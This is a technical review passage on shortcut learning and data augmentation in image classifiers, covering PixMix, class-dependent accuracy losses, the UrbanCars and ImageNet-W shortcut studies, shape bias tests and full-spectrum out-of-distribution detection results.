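A shortcut feature helps a network classify familiar pictures. Suppose the outline of a half-hidden animal favours "cow" over "camel" by 3 to 1, and the grass behind it favours "cow" by 9 to 1. If the two cues are independent within each class, the combined odds are 27 to 1, which gives "cow" a probability of 0.96. A network that ignores the background gives it only 0.75. If the same cow stands on sand, and sand favours "camel" by 9 to 1, the combined odds become 3 to 9. The network that uses the background now predicts "camel", while the network that ignores it still gives "cow" a probability of 0.75. Ignoring the background therefore makes a network less certain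 on typical pictures but more often correct on unusual ones. Clean accuracy is measured on typical pictures, so it can reflect the loss but not the gain.

Texture is more expensive to give up, because a cow's hide is real evidence of a cow. Krumpl and colleagues list three ResNet-50 networks that trained on stylized pictures:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.19% |
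| Stylized only | 60.22% |
| Stylized and ordinary | 74.68% |
| Stylized and ordinary, then ordinary only | 76.74% |

The last two rows are correct only if the supplement swaps these networks' labels, which seems likely. Training on stylized pictures alone lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Not all of that drop reflects the value of texture, since this network never trained on ordinary photographs. Adding ordinary photographs to the training set recovers most of the loss, and finishing training on them recovers the rest. The network trained only on stylized pictures is also worse at detection, with an average AUROC of 84.65% against 89.07% for ordinary training.

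PixMix leaves much of the texture visible, so it should reduce clean accuracy less. It still takes up training time, because with nine photographs in ten altered, each photograph appears with just a crop and a flip only about nine times in 90 epochs. The network must also use some of its capacity to recognise cows under patterns that never appear in the clean test. This should reduce accuracy more in a small network, which fits the loss with the ResNet-18, but none of these experiments varied only the size of the network.

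### Buying accuracy with different pictures

The choice of mixing set gives the user some control over the trade-off. On CIFAR-100, 300,000 photographs from the internet gave the lowest clean error of any mixing set, 19.6%, compared with 20.3% for fractal artworks and 21.5% for feature visualizations. Replacing the photographs with fractals raises clean error by 0.7 points, but it improves AUROC by 2.7 points and lowers corruption error by 2.2 points. Switching from fractals to feature visualizations raises clean error by another 1.2 points and improves only corruption error.

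On ImageNet, the full mixing set has a clean error of 22.6%, compared with 22.0% for fractals alone and 22.1% for visualizations from a ResNet alone. Its AUROC is only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than theirs, so fractals alone look like the better choice for large photographs.

On CIFAR-100, combining PixMix with CutMix gave a clean error of 19.9% and an AUROC of 89.5%, both slightly better than PixMix alone. Adding PixMix may therefore let users get CutMix's accuracy without most of its damage to detection.

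### Losses hidden in the average

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops of increasing strength, from keeping the whole image to keeping as little as 8% of it. On average over 20 networks per setting, stronger crops raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

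They also tested statistically whether cropping had raised accuracy for each class. With a ResNet-50, 2.6% of classes failed at 99% confidence. About 1% would fail by chance if cropping had no effect, so the problem is real but affects few classes. With two newer architectures, fewer than 1% of classes failed.

The harm can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist, which has 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used crops. This is an extreme case picked from thousands of classes, but it should concern anyone who chooses a network trained with augmentation for its high average accuracy.

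In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that faulty labels explain much of the damage. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows several objects or two class names fit equally well. When they scored the networks with annotations that allow several correct answers, the average accuracy loss in the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 points to 1. Under these annotations, accuracy on the barn spider class was highest with the strongest crops, so its apparent loss came from the labels. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points.

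Their explanation for the remaining losses starts from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, yet the label stays "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Accuracy falls on "wheel", but the cause is the cropping of "car". The remedy has to follow the same logic:

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
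| Mild crops for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Sparing the classes harmed by augmentation, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, reduced accuracy on those classes further. Adjusting augmentation for the classes that the misclassified examples were assigned to recovered 2.4 points of accuracy for the worst-hit group and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

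The problem also occurs with augmentations other than cropping. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the analysis to methods that mix training images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup on CIFAR-100 can increase confusion between related classes, and that RandAugment and colour changes often affect pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. PixMix's fractals disturb both colour and texture, so the classes to check first are those that differ mainly in their markings, such as similar species of spider. Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report only average accuracy for PixMix, so the size of the effect is unknown.

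*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes, and reports a training method that reduces this effect. Users also need to know which classes lose accuracy, which the range doesn't show. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing false negatives and false positives for each class. This comparison requires many test images per class. With 50 images of a class and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 7 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance.

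The detector's evaluation should include the same check. With twenty classes, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures overall could reject 40% of the pictures in one class and about 3% in the others. If that class matters to the user, this is a problem that neither AUROC nor FPR95 will reveal.

### Putting a price on the trade

Whether a loss of accuracy is worth a better detector depends on how often unfamiliar pictures arrive and what each mistake costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming pictures that are OOD, $c_o$ the cost of accepting one of them, and $c_m$ the cost of mislabelling a familiar picture. Suppose retraining lowers FPR95 by $\Delta F$, here the share of OOD pictures accepted, and raises the share of familiar pictures that get through with a wrong label by $\Delta e$. Both detectors accept 95% of familiar pictures, so the cost of wrongly rejecting them cancels out.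 Retraining pays if

$$\pi\, c_o\, \Delta F > (1-\pi)\, c_m\, \Delta e$$

A hypothetical system sorts 10,000 pictures a day, of which 2% are OOD. Each mislabelled picture costs $1 and each accepted OOD picture costs $20. A new network mislabels 0.6 percentage points more of the familiar pictures, about the loss on ImageNet-200, but its FPR95 is 5 points lower. Each day it makes 59 more labelling mistakes (0.6% of 9,800), which cost $59, and stops 10 more OOD pictures (5% of 200), which saves $200, for a net saving of $141.

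Other assumptions give very different answers. The table shows how far FPR95 must fall to make up for the same 0.6-point loss.

| Share of OOD pictures | Equal costs | OOD mistake costs 20 times as much | OOD mistake costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | impossible | 30 points | 6 points |
| 2% | 29 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 5.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.05 points |

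Krumpl and colleagues treat the share of OOD inputs as unknown, which is realistic before deployment. A user should therefore try a range of values for that share. If the decision changes within the range, a trial that counts OOD inputs is more useful than another round of training.

The change in clean error only approximates $\Delta e$. MSP also rejects some misclassified images, so the mistakes that reach the user may rise by less than clean error does. Directly counting the misclassified images that MSP accepts at the chosen threshold is better.

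For PixMix on full ImageNet, the trade-off is reversed. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, the 90-epoch network is more accurate than the ordinary one, but its average FPR95 is worse, at 44.60% against 42.05%. These figures probably use the other convention, in which FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures rejected, so they don't fit the formula above. If so, an operator who insists on catching 95% of unfamiliar pictures would have to check another 2.6% of the familiar ones by hand.

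Retraining is a one-off cost. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the overhead of PixMix as low, with about two augmentations per picture compared with up to nine for AugMix, but they give no running times. Fine-tuning on ImageNet for 90 epochs still passes 115 million pictures through the network. Computing new feature visualizations during training is substantially slower, and on CIFAR-100 it gave a worse clean error (21.1%) and AUROC (86.7%) than a ready-made mixing set. If retraining cost $3,000 in the invented example, the daily saving of $141 would repay it in about three weeks.

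## Testing whether reliance on shortcuts has fallen

Retraining can raise clean accuracy, corruption robustness and AUROC without reducing a network's reliance on a shortcut, such as using background grass to recognize cows. To measure that reliance, a tester has to change the grass while leaving the cow unchanged.

### Three versions of the same photograph

In the basic test, a network classifies each cow on three backgrounds: grass, where the shortcut agrees with the label; plain grey, where the shortcut is absent; and sand, where it points to "camel". The table gives invented accuracies for an old network and three possible replacements.

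| Background | Old network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 92% | 97% | 80% | 91% |
| Plain grey | 78% | 83% | 68% | 86% |
| Sand | 56% | 61% | 56% | 82% |
| Gap between grass and sand | 36 | 36 | 24 | 9 |

Network A is more accurate on every background but relies on the background as much as before. Network B's gap is smaller only because its accuracy on grass fell. Network C is the only real improvement, so the accuracies need to be reported along with the gaps. The grey background helps explain the old network's errors. Its accuracy falls by 14 points when the helpful cue is removed and by another 22 when a misleading one is added.

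Accuracy misses changes that are too small to alter the predicted class. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure reliance on a cue $q$ from the logits instead:

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

$x^{\setminus q}$ is the same picture without the cue, and $c$ is the class the network predicted for the original. If the cow logit falls from 6 on grass to 3.5 on grey, the reliance is 2.5, even if the network predicts "cow" both times. That difference would affect a detector that uses the logits. Wang and Lu also found that a cue's influence spreads through the network, so replacing the internal values at the cue's original location stops working in later layers. Editing the picture itself is therefore safer.

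Counting changed answers can miss redundant shortcuts that a test based on logits detects. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. The test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on logits found all eight.

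Any edit to an image can disturb a network, so the test needs a control edit of the same kind, such as moving a cow from one meadow to another. When Alavi used small pixel changes as the control, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits, but with controls of the same kind it confirmed none. Edits made by an image generator should also be checked, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in Alavi's experiments changed the type of background.

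The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests cover only known shortcuts. A model that stops relying on one of them may start relying on another that nobody has tested for.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, one of the datasets in the SPROD comparison, to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background and a second object on the right. The cars are classed as urban, such as sedans, or country, such as pickup trucks. In the 8,000 training pictures, the background (such as an alley for a sedan or a forest road for a truck) matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Each cue matches independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%.

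The test set contains every combination equally often. The table shows how many points accuracy falls, relative to the training mixture, when one or both cues are misleading. All networks are ResNet-50s, and the figures are averages of six runs.

| Training | Both mislead | Object misleads | Background misleads | Accuracy on the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 97.6% |
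| CutMix | 86.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 96.6% |
| Cutout | 71.4 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 97.8% |
| AugMix | 70.2 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2% |
| Mixup | 61.8 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 98.3% |
| CF+F | 19.4 | −0.4 | 16.0 | 96.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.7% |

CutMix is the clearest case of reliance on one shortcut rising as reliance on another falls. It more than halves the drop caused by a misleading object but triples the drop caused by a misleading background. This is probably because a pasted patch keeps a share of its source image's label even if it shows only an alley, so the network learns to associate alleys with "urban car".

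Li and colleagues count AugMix's 0.9-point increase for objects and Cutout's 0.5-point increase for backgrounds as amplified shortcuts, but increases this small could be due to chance. Each single-cue column is calculated from about 125 of the 500 test pictures, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points.

CF+F, which was designed to counter shortcuts, makes some training pictures by covering the car with grey and others by replacing everything around the car with noise. The noise hides both the background and the second object, but the network stops relying on the object and still relies on the background. Disturbing a cue during training therefore does not guarantee that the network stops using it.

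Using labels to remove one shortcut can also increase reliance on the other. When Li and colleagues discarded training pictures until the second object no longer predicted the car, the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Reweighting a dataset to remove one known shortcut, as Zhang and Ranganath did to improve detection, may carry the same risk.

Methods that guess the shortcut labels did no better, because the network learns the two cues, the background and the second object, at different times. After one epoch, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, they matched the background in 71.2% and the second object in about 71%. One such method trains again on the mistakes of an early network. It reduced reliance on the background when the early network had trained for one epoch, but increased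 that reliance when the early network had trained for two.

### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. No carton picture in the validation set has such a watermark, and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of those pictures, compared with 76% across all classes.

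The ImageNet-W test overlays a transparent watermark on the middle of every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% on these images, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark's appearance matters more than its particular words. Korean characters lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the English word "shortcut" lowered it by 6.

To compare remedies, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using augmentations that each targeted one cue. Watermark training printed random characters on pictures of all classes, and background training pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. The table shows how many points accuracy drops when each cue changes, except for cartons, where it shows how many points accuracy rises when a watermark is added. Lower is better in every column.

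| Last layer trained with | Watermark added | Gain on cartons | Texture repainted | Background from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Stylized pictures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each augmentation helps most with the cue it changes. Stylized pictures and swapped backgrounds probably leave the watermark shortcut about as strong as before. Li and colleagues conclude that they strengthen it, but the evidence in this table is weak. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so an increase from 30 to 36 points represents three pictures.

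The effect is larger in a network trained entirely on stylized pictures. Its drop on repainted pictures shrank from 69.0 to 4.3 points, but its gain on watermarked cartons rose from 40 to 52, and its drop on changed backgrounds rose from 5.5 to 7.8. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* shows that the gain on cartons rose because style transfer keeps outlines, which lets the watermark's characters survive the repainting and sometimes makes them stand out more. Swapping the background doesn't remove the watermark either, because the watermark lies over the object.

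### When a wider gap doesn't mean more reliance

Alavi offers a simple explanation for many of these results. Suppose each cue has a fixed strength and the network adds them up. The strength of the real object counts in favour of the correct answer, and each shortcut counts for or against it:

$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{mislead}} s_j$$

The answer is correct if $M$ is above zero. If training makes a shortcut useless for predicting the label, its strength becomes zero. Take a car with a strength of 2, a background with 3 and a second object with 2:

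| Test picture | Both shortcuts in use | Second object neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Background misleads | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Second object misleads | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Neutralising the second object makes the network fail when the background misleads, because it removes a cue that happened to correct the error. The background is no stronger than before. In this model, neutralising never worsens the worst case, and here it improves it from −3 to −1.

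Accuracy on images where both cues mislead can therefore help show whether the network has lost the support of one cue or relies more on the other. In UrbanCars, discarding images to neutralise the second object raised this accuracy from 28.8% to 30.7%, which is consistent with lost support. CutMix lowered it from 28.4% to 10.1%, which suggests that the network relied more on the background.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 85.8% where both were misleading. Neutralising both raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, neutralising four lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the others were misleading.

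### A separate last layer for each shortcut

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Last Layer Ensemble, starts from the observation that augmentations can interfere with each other. It works in three steps:

1. For each known shortcut, choose an augmentation that changes it.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture, and another on the originals. All of them share the earlier layers.
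3. Train one more layer to recognise which kind of alteration a picture resembles, and use its output to weight the logits of the others.

Training a single last layer on all the augmentations increased the drop on repainted ImageNet pictures from 61.0 to 66.8 points. Averaging the layers without the third step increased the watermark drop from 6.2 to 17.8 points.

On UrbanCars, the method cut the accuracy drop when both cues were misleading from 69.2 to 5.9 points, while accuracy on the training mixture fell by 0.9 points. The test favors this method because the method's training pictures swap the same two cues as the test. When only the last layer was retrained, the drop was still 43.3 points, so retraining that layer alone can leave much of the reliance on shortcuts in place. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but the user must know which shortcuts to expect.

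### Shape bias as a substitute test

A shape-against-texture test is much quicker than building pictures like these, but a higher shape bias doesn't prove that a network is more reliable. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the link in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes and added edge maps, which are line drawings that keep outlines but remove texture. The answers below are for 100 conflict pictures.

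| Added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Blends of stylized edge maps and photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape-based answers but slightly lowered robustness. The most robust network gave few shape-based answers. It was trained on half-and-half image blends, the closest of these methods to texture mixing. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on stylized images improves robustness because it makes the training images more varied, and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

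The ranking by shape bias depends on the measure. By the usual ratio, which ignores answers that match neither cue, the network trained on stylized photographs scores 94% and the one trained on edge maps scores 75%. The network trained on the blends is the most robust, but its score of 63% is still one of the lowest. The comparison is also slightly unfair to edge maps, because their loss had only 1% of its normal weight in the second stage of training.

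Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised shape bias with ordinary augmentations. They added one change at a time to a ResNet-50 and tested it on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training, each row adding to the last | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
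| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, without lowering clean accuracy. This makes sense because sketches lack the colours of photographs. The last three changes raised shape bias by 26 points but added less than a point on sketches and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. Measuring shape bias is therefore a poor substitute for testing on the distribution shift of interest.

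*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares generalization with shape bias and with two biases in spatial frequency (how coarse or fine a pattern is). One test keeps only a band of frequencies in the image. The other adds noise at different frequencies and records where accuracy collapses. Both tests could reveal a shortcut invisible to the eye.

### Methods aimed at a shortcut

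Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, designed an augmentation for frequency shortcuts. They first train a network and remove frequencies from the pictures of one class at a time. The frequencies the network needs for that class form a mask, its dominant frequency map. During the training of a new network, a share of the pictures from class $i$ keep only the frequencies in the map of another class $k$:

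$$\hat{x}_i = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{F}[x_i] \odot \text{DFM}_k\big], \qquad i \neq k$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into its frequencies. A truck filtered with the map for "ship" keeps the label "truck", so the ship frequencies no longer appear only in pictures labelled "ship". The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with half the pictures selected for filtering.

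| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 77.5% |
| DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| AutoAugment | 93.5% | 82.8% |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.7% | 84.4% |

DFM-X improves corruption accuracy less than AugMix, which wasn't designed to address shortcuts, and adds about a point when combined with it. But corruption accuracy doesn't show whether the model relies less on the shortcut frequencies. A direct test would filter new images with another class's map and compare accuracy before and after. Wang and colleagues also describe the maps as coming from test images. Computing them from separate data would keep test information from leaking into training.

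The texture penalty of Anilkumar Girija and colleagues acts on the network's features instead. Each training picture gets blur, speckle noise, colour changes or no alteration, and a small extra network tries to identify which. The main network is trained to make this harder, so it learns to discard the fine detail that would reveal the alteration. Used alone, the penalty cut texture answers on conflict pictures from 55% to 48% and left shape answers unchanged at 19%. Learned prototypes without the penalty raised texture answers to 63%. Combining the two lowered them to the 30% reported earlier.

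Clean accuracy fell from 99.06% to 98.16%, which Anilkumar Girija and colleagues call minimal. On their 1,600 test pictures, this means about 29 mistakes instead of 15. The penalty does not address backgrounds or accompanying objects, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce reliance on them.

Random alterations are riskier in medical images, where a patch may hide a small sign of disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of this condition in public collections were taken after treatment, so a network can learn to look for the chest drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients.

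Boland and colleagues train a teacher network on a small, hand-picked set of images without the shortcut. They then train a student network on a large dataset that contains the shortcut, while making it match the teacher's class probabilities at the final and intermediate layers. They report that this consistently outperformed ordinary training, augmentation-based methods and methods that use group labels on chest X-rays, skin photographs and synthetic brain scans. In many cases, the student performed nearly as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. The method avoids labelling the whole dataset, but someone must still recognise the shortcut well enough to exclude it from the teacher's training images.

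### Changing the right cue

Texture mixing can therefore affect reliance on a cue only if it disturbs that cue, and the CF+F result shows that disturbing it isn't always enough. Li and colleagues didn't test PixMix, so the middle column below is inferred from how PixMix alters a picture.

| Suspected shortcut | What PixMix tends to leave | Training change that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Layout and broad colours of the scene | Paste objects onto backgrounds from other classes |
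| Watermark | Strokes that show through the fractal | Print varied watermarks on pictures of every class |
| Co-occurring object | Its outline and position | Swap it for objects that accompany other classes |

A general augmentation can disturb a shortcut by accident, but the user has to measure the effect. AugMix never adds watermarks, but its overlapping altered copies may blur fine lettering, and full training with it reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 26.6 to 16.8 points. The accuracy gained on cartons when watermarks were added only fell from 40 to 36 points, a difference of two pictures, so the link between watermark and carton was almost intact.

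Alavi's results add two conditions for a targeted change. First, it should alter every training picture, because models still rely on shortcuts to some extent when half the pictures are unaltered. With PixMix, about 40% of pictures contain nothing from the mixing set. Second, the change must not alter the object. In the bird experiment with only the background neutralised, pasting the wrong bird into 5% of the training pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Checking a few hundred results by eye is worthwhile before swapping backgrounds across a whole collection.

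## Judging reliability under deployment shift

After deployment, known classes change in appearance and new classes turn up. Suppose a wildlife camera that has learned to recognise dogs from clear photographs records a dog through a wet lens, and then a pangolin, which is not one of its classes. The blurred dog gets an MSP of 0.45 and the pangolin 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the system wrongly rejects the dog and assigns the pangolin to a known class. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 accepts both, and raising it to 0.65 rejects both. No threshold can accept the dog and reject the pangolin, because the pangolin has the higher score.

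### Whether to reject a blurred dog

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the blurred picture of a dog. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. And if the system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags a picture, flagging blurry pictures wastes the classifier's robustness, because the user never sees its correct answers.

Other researchers disagree. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats covariate shift as something a detector should catch, because it can make a network's output unreliable. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider ink marks on a skin photograph a reason to reject it, even though the lesion is of a known type.

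*TrustLoRA* (2025) describes failure detection, a middle course that accepts a picture of a known class only if the classifier labels it correctly. If a classifier correctly labels 60 of 100 blurred pictures of dogs, a perfect full-spectrum detector accepts all 100, including the 40 with wrong labels. A detector that rejects every blurred picture avoids the 40 wrong labels but loses the 60 correct ones. Perfect failure detection accepts only the 60 correctly labelled pictures. This is the best outcome for a user who acts on the labels, but a full-spectrum test would count the 40 rejections as errors.

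### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 uses the same OOD images as the standard ImageNet test but adds three collections of shifted images to the in-distribution set. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage, such as blur or snow. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

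Besides MSP, Zhang and colleagues used two other scores. SHE compares a picture's feature vector with the average vector of its predicted class. GradNorm measures the size of the gradients a picture produces in the network's weights. Each cell gives near-OOD then far-OOD AUROC, in percent, except in the last column, which gives classification accuracy on all the familiar pictures, including shifted ones.

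| Training | MSP | SHE | GradNorm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79 / 72.32 | 61.21 / 83.04 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 54.35% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 62.09 / 74.37 | 66.64 / 82.64 | 65.27 / 81.62 | 55.44% |
| RandAugment | 61.36 / 72.07 | 64.41 / 76.68 | 63.27 / 76.08 | 55.57% |
| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 69.66 / 83.06 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 57.46% |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 / 75.40 | 68.27 / 78.85 | 65.66 / 76.27 | 57.82% |
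| PixMix | 62.51 / 73.47 | 65.02 / 77.03 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 57.27% |
| RegMixup | 61.32 / 72.87 | 64.71 / 81.23 | 61.86 / 79.98 | 55.55% |

Most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC compared with the standard test. For the ordinary network, MSP falls from 76.02% to 60.79% and SHE from 73.78% to 61.21%. MOS, a training method that groups classes into broader categories, falls the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

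With MSP, PixMix gains 1.7 points on near-OOD images and 1.2 on far-OOD images. With SHE, it gains 3.8 near-OOD points but loses 6.0 far-OOD points, and with GradNorm it loses 13.5 far-OOD points. AugMix with SHE has the best near-OOD result in the table and gains 0.02 far-OOD points. The other five augmentations do worse than ordinary training on far-OOD images with SHE, and all six do worse with GradNorm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps in the full-spectrum test but not clearly with far-OOD inputs, which understates the far-OOD losses with SHE and GradNorm.

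These results also give an estimate for the shifted pictures alone, because AUROC is an average over the familiar pictures. The test uses 45,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 from ImageNet-C. With the 30,000 pictures of ImageNet-R and the 10,000 of ImageNet-V2, that makes 50,000 shifted ones:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{45}{95}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + \tfrac{50}{95}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}$$

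The near-OOD figures of 60.79% and 76.02% for the ordinary network with MSP imply about 47% on the shifted pictures. So this network scores a known class in an unfamiliar form below a new class slightly more often than above it. PixMix and AugMix both raise the estimate to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The benchmark leaves pictures of the new classes unaltered, but a wet lens would blur the pangolin too, which might also lower its score. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports results for corrupted versions of five OOD sets, where the average AUROC is 61.7% for MSP, 63.7% for ASH and 86.5% for ODIN, an older score that slightly perturbs each picture before computing its softmax probabilities. ViM, which combines logits with features, reaches only 21.0%, so it usually ranks the unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than those from known classes. In the standard far-OOD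 test of Zhang and colleagues, however, both ASH and ViM beat ODIN. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also finds that a version of ASH is the best of its type in the full-spectrum test. A score that does well on clear pictures, or under one kind of shift, may therefore do badly under another.

### Damaged photographs and drawings

Accepting a shifted picture is useful only if the classifier still labels it correctly. PixMix's advantage is clearest in accuracy on shifted pictures. The table shows the ImageNet results of Hendrycks and colleagues, and lower is better in every column. The ImageNet-C figures appear to use that test's usual scale, on which AlexNet, an early network, scores 100, rather than percentages of pictures misclassified.

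| Training | ImageNet-C, corruption error | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-R, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2 | 63.8% | 19.7% |
| Cutout | 76.9 | 64.8% | 14.6% |
| Mixup | 72.7 | 62.3% | 44.6% |
| CutMix | 77.8 | 66.5% | 43.5% |
| AutoAugment | 73.8 | 61.9% | 12.6% |
| AugMix | 71.0 | 61.7% | 13.2% |
| Stylized and ordinary photographs | 70.9 | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 60.1% | 11.0% |

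Longer training probably explains little of PixMix's gain on corruptions. In the same comparison, Cutout matches PixMix's clean accuracy, but its corruption error is only 1.3 points below the baseline's, while PixMix's is 12.4 points below.

The gain is smaller on renditions, such as cartoons and sculptures. PixMix still misclassifies six in ten of them. Stylized training does better, as expected of a method that changes the style of its training images. Mixup and CutMix more than double the calibration error on renditions, so a user who takes their probabilities at face value would be badly misled.

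### How similar the test is to the training

Robustness researchers usually remove the test corruptions from the training augmentations, but this may not be enough, because the remaining augmentations can resemble those corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks without motion blur and tested them on it. Networks trained on shifted copies of each picture laid over each other did much better than the baseline, while colour changes brought no gain. The overlaid copies look like a blur, so these networks had in effect trained on something similar to the test corruption.

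To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each alteration changes a network's features on average. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \rVert$$

Here $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, $f(a)$ is the average feature change from one alteration $a$, and $\bar f(c)$ is the average feature change from the corruption $c$. Because of the minimum, one close match is enough. This fits another of their experiments, in which a network stayed accurate on pictures with impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) until almost none of its training pictures contained that noise.

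They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for changes in brightness.

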